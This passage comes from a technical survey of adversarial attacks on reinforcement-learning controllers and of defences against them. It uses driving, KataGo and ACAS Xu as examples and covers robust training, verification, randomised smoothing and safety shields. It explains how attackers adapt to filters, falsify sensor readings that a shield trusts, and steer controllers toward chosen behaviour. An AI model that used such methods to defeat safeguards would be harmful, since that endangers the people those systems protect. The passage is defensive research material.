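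Training a second agent is expensive, so a method called WocaR-RL estimates the worst case without one. It first calculates the set $A(s)$ of actions that an attacker could induce in state $s$ with a permitted false observation. It then trains a network to estimate the return if the worst of those actions follows at every later step:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat{a})$$

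The policy learns to prefer actions that score high on this estimate. At the left turn, creeping up to the edge of the junction might have a high ordinary value because it saves time later, but a low worst-case value because one false reading there could put the car in front of traffic.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, dispensed with the extra network too. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from ordinary training episodes by giving more weight to episodes that an attack would make more likely:

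$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} \right) R(\tau_i)$$

$R(\tau_i)$ is the return of episode $i$, and the product is the episode's weight. $\pi_{\text{wc}}$ approximates the lowest probability an attacker could give an action that turned out better than expected, or the highest for one that turned out worse. Because the weight is a product over many steps, it can quickly become extreme. If an attacker could cut the probability of every good action by a fifth, a 30-step episode of good actions would have a weight of about 0.001. Andam and colleagues therefore raise the budget gradually during training and apply the formula to short stretches of each episode.

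They compared six methods on three simulated robots and tested each trained controller against 2,328 learned attackers. Each pair in the table gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under any of these attackers. RADIAL, one of the methods in the table, minimises an upper bound on the ordinary training loss under attack.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
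| Penalty for changing the action | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| ATLA with director and actor | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots, though its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah was only 2 percent. WocaR-RL had the highest normal return on two robots but the lowest worst-case return on all three. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to WocaR-RL and ATLA, because Andam and colleagues tested each method alone, whereas earlier studies combined those two with the penalty.

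Venkatesh and colleagues found that worst-case reasoning at run time can matter more than training. In one task, the controller had to reach a goal on a continuous map. Under an attack matched to each controller, ordinary Q-learning had an average return of −20.8. A controller that practised under attack, but learned ordinary values and chose actions by the ordinary rule, did only slightly better, at −16.1. The full method, which also used worst-case reasoning at run time, scored 2.0. Networks that had learned ordinary values averaged 1.9 across five runs when they used the worst-case rule at run time. The run-time rule requires extra computation at every step.

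### Attackers who know about the defence

Another group of defences leaves the controller unchanged and filters its observations. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) averaged the outputs of three filters: one that added random noise, a network trained to reconstruct clean observations, and one that kept only the main patterns in the data. Under a one-step gradient attack, average collisions per episode fell from 0.50 to 0.09 in simulated highway driving and from 0.69 to 0.02 when merging.

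However, they computed the attack against the policy without its filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could compute gradients through them too, averaging over many samples of the random noise. The experiment therefore shows protection only from an attacker who doesn't know the car has a defence.

Filters can also worsen a controller's performance. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of controller, attack and filter on a lunar-landing task and a highway-driving task, but left adversarial training for future work. They averaged each controller's return over several attack budgets and divided it by its normal return, so a score of 1 means no loss. Under a multi-step attack, averaging the last three observations raised the SAC lander's score from 0.59 to 0.75. On the highway, the SAC driver lost nothing under attack without a filter, but the same averaging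 cut its score to about 0.54, and an attack detector cut it to about 0.16.

The PPO highway driver scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every filter. A controller that took the same action whatever it observed would also get that score, so the result isn't good evidence of robustness.

A fair test has to let the attacker adapt to the defence, because a manufacturer finalises its defence before it sells the car, and an attacker can then buy one and study it. In an adaptive test, engineers freeze the finished controller with all its safeguards, train new attackers against it, and report the worst result. CARRL has not been tested this way.

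Testing a defence against one new attacker isn't enough. Andam and colleagues tried 432 settings of the director-and-actor attack against six defences and found that the most damaging settings for one defence were mostly different from those for another. An engineer who reuses settings that worked elsewhere may conclude that a fragile controller is robust. Testing with too few attackers can also hide a weakness. If one in a hundred attackers could break a defence, a test with 30 chosen at random would miss the problem 74 percent of the time. Even a test with 2,328 attackers shows only that the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst one found.

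A high average return can hide failures against particular attackers. In one comparison by Andam and colleagues, the controller with the best average return across attackers failed catastrophically against some of them, while another controller had no such failures. Results also depend on what the attacker knows. On a small grid, Venkatesh and colleagues' full method had an average return of −159 against attackers who saw only the true position and −435 against attackers who could also see which positions the controller considered possible.

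### Nine rounds of Go

The most thorough test of adversarial training so far used KataGo, a superhuman Go program that a weak attacker had beaten by capturing large rings of stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that newly trained attackers could beat all three defences they tested. Go should be a favourable case for the defender because the rules are fixed, each turn allows a limited number of moves, and people can teach beginners how to avoid the trap.

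KataGo's developer had already added one defence. From December 2022, the developer started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions like those the attacker had created. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues continued training the attacker against it, the attacker's win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent. The extra training used 8 percent as much computing power as the defence, and the attacker changed its strategy only slightly.

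Another attacker exploited a different weakness, leading KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. This attacker won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, well above the roughly 64 it needs to play at a superhuman level. The developer added examples of this attack and of a newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

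For the second defence, they automated this exchange. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its normal play. It quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each attacker it trained against. But the attacker from the last round still won 42 percent of games against the final KataGo when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

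Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They started from an early version of the original attacker and used less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the final KataGo. The new attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring. It won only 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096, so the defence had made attacks harder when KataGo could search more deeply, but a driving controller has no time for such a search.

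The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but a fine-tuned ring attacker won 78 percent of games against it. The original attacker won 2.5 percent without further training.

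Since the type of network has largely been ruled out as the cause, the most likely cause is the way these programs train. According to KataGo's developer, self-play covers ordinary fights between groups of stones fairly well, but it rarely produces rings, so the network has too little data to learn how they work. Rings also come in a huge number of variations, differing in size, in whether the stones inside are safe, and in how many moves each side needs to capture the other. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to rings, which leaves many separate flaws. An attacker needs to find only one, and training against that attacker may not fix the others.

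Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Because defending against a known attack takes little computing power, training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, but most of the computing power would go into finding the attacks. For cars, the collection would have to cover far more than the legal moves on a board.

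### What robustness costs

A controller must respond to some real differences in traffic that are no larger than the false ones an attacker can create. Suppose the left-turn car should brake with an action of −0.3 when the nearest oncoming car is close and accelerate with an action of 0.4 when it is far away, and the attacker can misreport the distance by up to 10 metres. If engineers want no false reading to change the action by more than 0.1, the controller has to shift from braking to accelerating gradually, as the oncoming car's distance increases by at least 70 metres. For much of that range the car would brake or accelerate only weakly, and it could creep into the junction, which can be more dangerous than waiting or going.

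The controller could instead wait whenever it is in doubt, but such caution greatly reduced returns on Venkatesh and colleagues' small grid. With no attacker present, ordinary Q-learning had an average return of 7.4, while the worst-case method averaged −687 and reached the 1,000-step limit in about 70 percent of its episodes. The budget was unusually large there, since the attacker could misreport the position by one square on a map only five squares wide. On the continuous map, with a smaller budget, the worst-case method averaged 3.7, slightly below Q-learning's 4.1.

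Robustness does not always lower normal performance, as the penalised Humanoid controller shows. But Advis had the lowest normal return of the six methods on Hopper, 27 percent below the penalty's, and CARRL drove more slowly than ordinary PPO. Robust training also takes longer. In Andam and colleagues' timings, the penalty took nearly twice as long as ordinary PPO, and ATLA with a director and actor took almost four times as long. Advis took about 40 percent longer when its batches were similar in size to the other methods'.

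### Changes outside the training budget

All of these training methods assume a particular set of possible attacks. The penalty, for example, reduces changes in action inside the budget but does not limit them just outside it. CARRL's protection also weakened sharply at the largest budget tested.

A realistic attack may also change a few inputs by a large amount. If a pattern on an oncoming car makes the detector miss the car, four of the 26 inputs could change by far more than 0.05 while the rest stay accurate. Training against small changes to all 26 gives little reason to expect safe behaviour in that case. An attack's perturbations may also be linked from one step to the next. *TCRL* (2026) presents a training method for such attacks and argues that existing robust training for controllers with safety limits handles them poorly.

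An attacker may also want to steer a controller towards a chosen behaviour rather than lower its return. For example, an attacker might make cars slow down at one crossing to cause congestion. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, studies such attacks. The attacker first records demonstrations of the desired behaviour, then learns to falsify the controller's observations so that a second network cannot distinguish the controller's behaviour from the demonstrations. The attacker does not need access to the controller's weights, and in one version does not need to see its actions either.

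Training against attackers who minimise the return does not prepare a controller for attackers who want a specific behaviour, because the defender cannot know which behaviour they will choose. Penalising the controller for changing its action under attack still helps, because it makes the controller harder to steer towards any behaviour. Yamabe and colleagues proved that sensitivity matters most early in an episode, when a changed action can affect everything that follows, so they weakened the penalty over time. Compared with a constant penalty, this improved performance on the original task by 28.2 percent with similar robustness. A car in continuous traffic, however, has no obvious start of an episode, so engineers would have to decide when the strong penalty should apply.

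## Proving limits on a controller and enforcing them while it runs

A *certificate* is a proof that a property holds for every observation in a stated set, including observations that no attacker has tried. For the left-turn car, the set might be every observation within a perturbation budget of 0.05, and the property might be that the car keeps waiting. When engineers cannot find a certificate, they can still add a separate component that blocks dangerous actions while the car is driving.

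### Pushing a set of observations through a network

The simplest way to bound a network's actions is *interval propagation*, which replaces each input number with a lowest and a highest possible value. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and adds a constant $b$. The sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lowest value and every input with a negative weight is at its highest:

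$$\underline{z} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i \, \underline{x}_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i \, \overline{x}_i$$

Here $\underline{x}_i$ and $\overline{x}_i$ are the lowest and highest values of input $i$. Swapping them gives the highest possible sum. Many networks then apply a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so an interval from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2. Repeating this layer by layer produces an interval that must contain every action the network could output. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds can become too loose to be useful, especially in very deep networks.

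A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show where the looseness comes from. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use this one as a running example:

$$z_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad z_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = z_1 + z_2$$

Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron then lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation puts $y$ between 0 and 2. In fact, $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. The upper bound of 2 assumes that both neurons can reach 1 together, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The network would satisfy a safety rule that required $y$ to stay below 1.5, but interval propagation could not prove this.

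Splitting the input range at 0 makes the bound exact. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, $z_1$ is always 0, and when $x$ is between 0 and 1, $z_2$ is always 0. In both cases $y$ is at most 1. But a network with 300 ReLUs could require up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

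*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes an improvement that needs less computation. It keeps each neuron's value as a formula in the original inputs for as long as possible. If one neuron computes $x + 2$ and another computes $x + 1$, their difference is exactly 1, but bounding each neuron separately would give a range from −1 to 3. When a ReLU might be either on or off, as with both ReLUs in the earlier example, the method switches to a plain interval for that neuron.

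### What a certificate can promise

Researchers use the word "certificate" for guarantees of quite different strength.

| Property certified | Example at the left turn | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The car keeps waiting for every observation within the budget of the current one | The network |
| Return | The average return under attack stays above 15 | The network, and either many sample episodes or a model of the car and traffic |
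| Closed-loop safety | The car never collides from any starting state in a given set | The network, and a model of the car, the other vehicles and the sensor errors |

An action can be certified and still be bad. If the car wrongly pulls out, the certificate proves only that no small perturbation would change that action. Certifying the action at every step would guarantee the return, but the argument fails if any step lacks a certificate. Even a guaranteed return may allow crashes, as the reckless car with an average return of 25.4 showed.

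Some action certificates also rely on the network's own Q-value estimates. Björn Lütjens and colleagues' method uses interval bounds to find the lowest Q-value each action could have within the budget, then takes the action with the highest of these values. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee covers the network's estimate of the return, not the return itself.

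### Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance system

The best-studied example of neural-network verification is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Engineers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, computed the best advice by dynamic programming and stored it in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. These networks were not trained by deep reinforcement learning.

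The methods still apply to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because a verifier needs only the trained weights. But the engineers could use a table as a reference for checking the networks, and a reinforcement-learning controller usually has no equivalent.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks is used.

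Reluplex, a method by Katz and colleagues, searches for an input that breaks a given rule. It writes the network as a set of linear equations, with a separate condition for each ReLU, and adds the requirement that the rule fails. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can handle everything except the ReLU conditions. Reluplex therefore allows temporary violations of those conditions and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. If the search rules out every case, the rule holds for every input in the stated range.

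| Rule | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (lower is better) | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, broken by 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
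| Advice is consistent within a particular region (six versions) | 1 each | Proved for 4, broken by 1, ran out of time on 1 |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The single violation in the last row was a real discrepancy with the table, and they said retraining would address it.

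Katz and colleagues also tested whether small perturbations changed the advice at five arbitrary inputs of one network. For three of them, they proved that no perturbation of up to 0.1 in each input changed the advice. For the other two, they proved the same for perturbations of up to 0.025, but some perturbation of 0.05 or less did change the advice. The longest of these proofs took about four hours. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitored rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully guarantee the results. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks.

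### From single answers to whole flights

None of these rules guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. A network may correctly advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and then advise something else a second later. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole flights by combining the same networks with a model of how the aircraft move.

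The model was as favourable as possible, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each piece of advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. A flight counted as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from these near-collisions. For each group of unsafe states, they computed which states could have led there one second later, kept those in which the network would have given the advice needed to get there, and repeated the process. If the chain reached a state where the aircraft were still more than 18.5 kilometres apart, they had found a flight from a legitimate start to a near-collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, so they only had to run it on a finite list of inputs.

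The search found unsafe flights within a minute, and they were still unsafe when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft approaching from behind, but the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder was passing directly behind the drone, where the input for its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although both values represent the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

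They then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved that the rounded system had no unsafe flights when the drone's speed was between about 305 and 366 metres per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. At slightly lower speeds the proof failed, and they found an unsafe flight of the original system at 294 metres per second.

Random testing would probably have missed that flight. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of simulations, each with 1.5 million runs, the number engineers had used to evaluate an earlier version. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch included about 17 unsafe flights. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, as in the flight at 294 metres per second, there were about seven unsafe flights in all 150 million simulations, and the drone flew no faster than about 105 metres per second in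 any of them.

Earlier analyses were less conclusive. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved the safety of two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of the real collision avoidance systems. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) analysed the ACAS Xu networks but could not complete a proof, which makes sense now that we know the system was unsafe.

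Bak and Tran's proof covers only the rounded system, and the original could behave differently between grid points. They suggest installing the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the aircraft uses the system the proof covers. The method would work for a network of any size or type, since it only needs to run the network, but the number of grid points grows too quickly with the number of inputs to handle a controller with 26.

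### Training a controller that is easier to verify

For controllers with more inputs, verifiers usually use *reachability analysis*, which works forwards from a set of possible starting states. They bound the actions the network could take, use a model of the machine to bound the next states, and repeat. If the resulting sets contain no unsafe state, the closed loop is safe as long as the model is accurate.

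Loose bounds are more damaging here than in a single pass because each step's excess becomes part of the next step's input. Suppose the true spread of states shrinks by 10 percent at every step, but the calculation overestimates each new spread by 15 percent. The computed set then grows by 3.5 percent per step. After 30 steps it is 2.8 times its original size, while the true spread has shrunk to 4 percent of its original size.

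One solution is to train a network whose bounds stay tight. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) did this for image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They found that interval bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks, but that a network can adapt if training takes the bounds into account.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues applied this idea to control in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and published their full results in 2026. At each training step, they pass the whole set of permitted observations through the policy and penalise the width of the resulting set of actions. They represent the sets as *zonotopes*, which consist of a centre and a list of directions in which the values can move together. Zonotopes capture some of the dependencies that plain intervals ignore.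 Zhang and colleagues' earlier penalty could also use a calculated bound, but it covered only the policy's output, whereas Wendl and colleagues verified the whole control loop.

Wendl and colleagues tested small networks, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, on a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and simplified drones. Reachability analysis gave useful guarantees for their controllers under perturbations up to nine times as large as for controllers trained with the other methods. The new controllers were also much quicker to verify. On the navigation task, one verification tool needed 2 seconds for the new controller and 423 seconds for an ordinary one. All four tools they tried could verify the new controller, but only two could verify the ordinary one.

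Controllers trained against particular attacks did better under those attacks, but their guaranteed performance was no better than that of ordinary controllers. A loose calculation can also produce a low guarantee, so they may still have been less fragile than ordinary controllers, but an engineer who needs a proof could not rely on that.

The method reduces performance, since a drone trained for the largest perturbations reached its target more slowly. It also needs an accurate model, because the guarantee may not hold if the real machine differs from the model. Verification tools cannot yet handle the simulated walking robots common in reinforcement-learning research, so Wendl and colleagues could show that the Hopper robot did better under attack but could not prove a guarantee for it.

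### Guarantees from added noise

*Randomised smoothing* gives weaker guarantees but does not require analysing the network's weights or modelling the environment. The controller adds random noise to each observation before choosing an action. A small malicious change to an observation then has little effect, because the resulting noisy observations are mostly ones that could have occurred without an attack.

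Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used smoothing to certify single actions of controllers that choose from a short list. They average each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action scores $q_1$ and the runner-up $q_2$, the choice cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

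where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_2 = 0.6$, the radius $r$ is about 0.029. This limits the combined size of the changes, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Spread evenly over 26 inputs, it allows a change of only 0.006 in each, or just over a metre of distance if 200 metres is scaled to 1. More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings the two scores closer together, so it may reduce the radius.

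Kumar and colleagues certified whole episodes instead. Let $p$ be the probability of a good outcome, such as finishing the turn without a crash, when the controller adds noise and nobody is attacking. Let $B$ be the combined size of all the attacker's changes over the episode. Then

$$P(\text{good outcome under attack}) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound holds even against an attacker that watches the episode and saves its budget for the moments that matter most. They also proved that no better bound is possible without further assumptions about the task.

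If the left-turn car succeeds in 99 percent of episodes with noise of 0.1, an attacker with a total budget of 0.1 cannot push its success rate below 91 percent. But changing all 26 inputs by 0.03 on five steps, as in Wei and colleagues' weakest test, uses a total budget of 0.34, which lowers the guaranteed success rate to 14 percent. Restoring it to 90 percent would take noise of about 0.33, a typical error of 65 metres in every distance, and the car would still have to succeed 99 percent of the time with that noise. Smoothing therefore protects against attacks that are small over the whole episode, but offers little protection against the attacks that defeated the PPO driver.

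The certificates were still useful in experiments on four simple tasks. For pole balancing and one round of Pong, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee a higher average return under any attack within some budgets than an undefended controller earned under an actual attack. The certificates became much weaker for a full game of Pong. They are also statistical, estimated from 10,000 episodes at 95 percent confidence, and a certificate from a simulator does not cover roads that differ from it.

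*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower bound on average return directly, as the solution of an optimisation problem. In September 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extended this method to a measure that also counts how much the return varies:

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2} \text{Var}(G)$$

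Here $G$ is the return, and a negative $\beta$ penalises variation. The measure can reverse the ranking of the two cars in the opening example. With $\beta = -0.5$, the reckless car, which crashes in one episode in twenty, scores about 19, below the cautious car's 20.8.

The researchers trained controllers for a simulated lunar lander, pole balancing and a machine-maintenance task with different values of $\beta$, then compared their guaranteed scores. Moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the guarantee, particularly for large perturbations, but too much lowered it. For the lander, the guarantee improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The maintenance task suggests why, since a risk-averse controller there repairs the machine when it is less worn, so a misread wear level is less likely to change its decision. An extremely cautious controller, however, wastes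 money on repairs.

The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved for their own bound that the worst-case attack uses its whole budget on the first step. The 2026 paper assumes the same holds for the new measure without proving it, so its guarantees against attacks later in an episode are less certain.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A *shield*, or safety filter, checks each action before it reaches the throttle or brakes. This works without a proof about the network, because the shield can overrule any action the network outputs. It can also limit the damage from an undiscovered backdoor, if the trigger does not also affect the shield's sensors.

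Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common design. Engineers supply a simplified model of the world as a Markov decision process and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as a collision within the next 30 steps. A program then calculates the risk of each action $a$ in each state $s$, assuming that the system takes the safest available action at every later step:

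$$\text{risk}_n(s, a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a) \, \min_{a'} \text{risk}_{n-1}(s', a')$$

The subscript is the number of steps remaining. The shield allows every action whose risk is below a chosen threshold, and the network picks one of those. If there are none, the shield uses the safest action or a fixed one, such as braking. The result is a table of allowed actions, so the model must have a manageable number of states.

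For continuous quantities such as distance and speed, engineers can use a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive or zero when the state is safe. At every step the filter requires

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \eta)\, h(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. The safety margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\eta$ per step, so it can approach zero but never become negative. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the network's proposal.

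Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 12 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from speed $v$, so a suitable barrier function is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the vehicle. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so $h$ is 2. Let $\eta$ be 0.5 and each step last 0.1 seconds, which means that $h$ must be at least 1 after the next step.

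If the network proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the filter rejects the proposal because $h$ would fall to 0.4. It holds the speed constant instead, which leaves $h$ at exactly 1. On the next step $h$ must be at least 0.5, which requires braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared. The filter brakes harder as the car gets closer. It always has a permitted action, because full braking leaves $h$ unchanged.

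*Switching to a backup controller* is simpler still. The backup could be a short program that applies full braking, and a monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the car in time after the network's next action. In the same example, the monitor would let the car accelerate for one step because $h$ would still be positive. Accelerating for a second step would make $h$ negative, so the monitor switches to the backup, and the car stops about 0.4 metres short of the vehicle. Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup. The ride is less comfortable than with a barrier function, but the network is less restricted before the switch.

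These safeguards depend on accurate models as much as closed-loop proofs do. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 metres per second squared, a filter designed for 5 could let the car get within 10 metres of an obstacle at 10 metres per second, and full braking would end in a collision at about 6 metres per second. Stopping is also not always a safe fallback. A car halfway through a left turn may be safer clearing the junction, so the shield has to allow or block the turn before the car enters, based on an assumption about how fast oncoming drivers might accelerate.

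### When the filter trusts the same false reading

The filter has a more basic weakness if an attacker can falsify the readings it uses. Suppose the attacker adds 10 metres to the measured distance to the stationary vehicle, as a budget of 0.05 would allow. When the car is 12 metres away, the filter receives a reading of 22, computes $h$ as 12 instead of 2, and approves acceleration. Even if the network only keeps the car's speed constant, the filter does not brake until the car is about a metre from the vehicle, and the car hits it at almost 10 metres per second.

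The filter's calculation was correct, but its guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold at the true state, and the filter checked it at a false one. The same false reading that makes the network accelerate also makes the filter classify acceleration as safe, so the two fail together. A filter therefore provides little protection against this attack unless it has better information than the network.

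One safeguard is to allow for the largest plausible sensor error. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) requires the barrier condition to hold for every state consistent with the readings, not just the most likely one. Like the worst-case rule for controllers with memory, this makes the car more cautious even when nobody is attacking. If the distance could be wrong by 10 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to keep 20 metres away instead of 10. The margin covers only errors up to its own size, so it would not help if the detector missed the vehicle altogether.

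One way to protect a safety filter from sensor attacks is to give it its own sensor. Another is to have it choose an action that is safe in every state the system could be in. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) takes this second approach. It covers an attacker who knows everything about the system and can set several sensors to any value, leaving too few reliable sensors to determine the true state. The paper derives exactly which states are still possible, and the filter uses that set to choose its action.

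For example, a camera might report a distance of 22 metres and a radar 12. If either could be under attack, the filter has to act as if the vehicle were 12 metres away. This prevents the collision, but it also lets an attacker stop the car by making one sensor report an obstacle that does not exist, and sudden braking on a fast road is itself dangerous. A third sensor would let the filter outvote a single false one, provided the sensors fail independently. The projected pattern in the Florida experiment exploited a weakness shared by several stereo cameras, so adding more of them might not help, whereas a radar does not measure distance by matching visual patterns.

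In some situations, no action is safe in every state the system might be in. If one sensor reports a car braking ahead and another reports a lorry closing in from behind, stopping and continuing could each be wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore also derive conditions that engineers can check before deployment to make sure the chosen safe set works under every attack the system might face. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) tested a filter of this kind on a drone with two sensor units. The filter kept the drone out of forbidden areas while one unit was under attack. This result on real hardware is encouraging, although keeping a drone out of fixed areas is much simpler than controlling a car among other drivers.

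### Explaining why a shield blocked an action

A shield computed from a model may be a table of many thousands of states, which is almost as hard to read as a network. A single decision tree for the whole table also tends to be too large, because a shield allows several actions in most states. Rieder and colleagues instead produce a series of small trees, each covering a narrower question than the one before.

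In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an object is at position 7, and an operator asks why the shield will not let the vehicle hold its speed. The top-level tree sorts states into four groups:

- *safe*, where every action has an acceptable risk
- *critical*, where only some actions do
- *dangerous*, where none does
- *unsafe*, where the violation has already happened.

One tree classifies this state as critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away. The next tree covers only critical states, and shows that braking is the only permitted action because the distance is less than 5 metres. If the operator asks for more detail, the program explains that holding the speed would take the vehicle to position 5, and from there it would hit the object within two steps even if it braked.

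These trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields they described. They require no information beyond the model and safety rule that the shield already needs. Because they describe a component whose rules engineers specified, rather than imitating a network, an investigator can check each step against the model.

The trees do not explain why the network proposed holding its speed, and any false reading carries over into their explanations. Under the 10-metre attack, the explanation would be that every action was safe because the object was 14 metres away, which would falsely reassure an operator. The explanation would still be useful after a crash, because an investigator could compare the 14 metres with the position of the wreckage and see that the distance reading was wrong.

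## Justifying deployment where failures are costly

Proofs and safety filters depend on assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drivers. Before a manufacturer sells a car with a learned controller, someone has to argue in writing that those assumptions hold on real roads. Engineers call this argument a *safety case*. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), a law firm's overview of new UN rules, describes a safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, which an authority then reviews.

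For the left-turn car, the main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds and weather it was built for. That claim depends on several others.

| Claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
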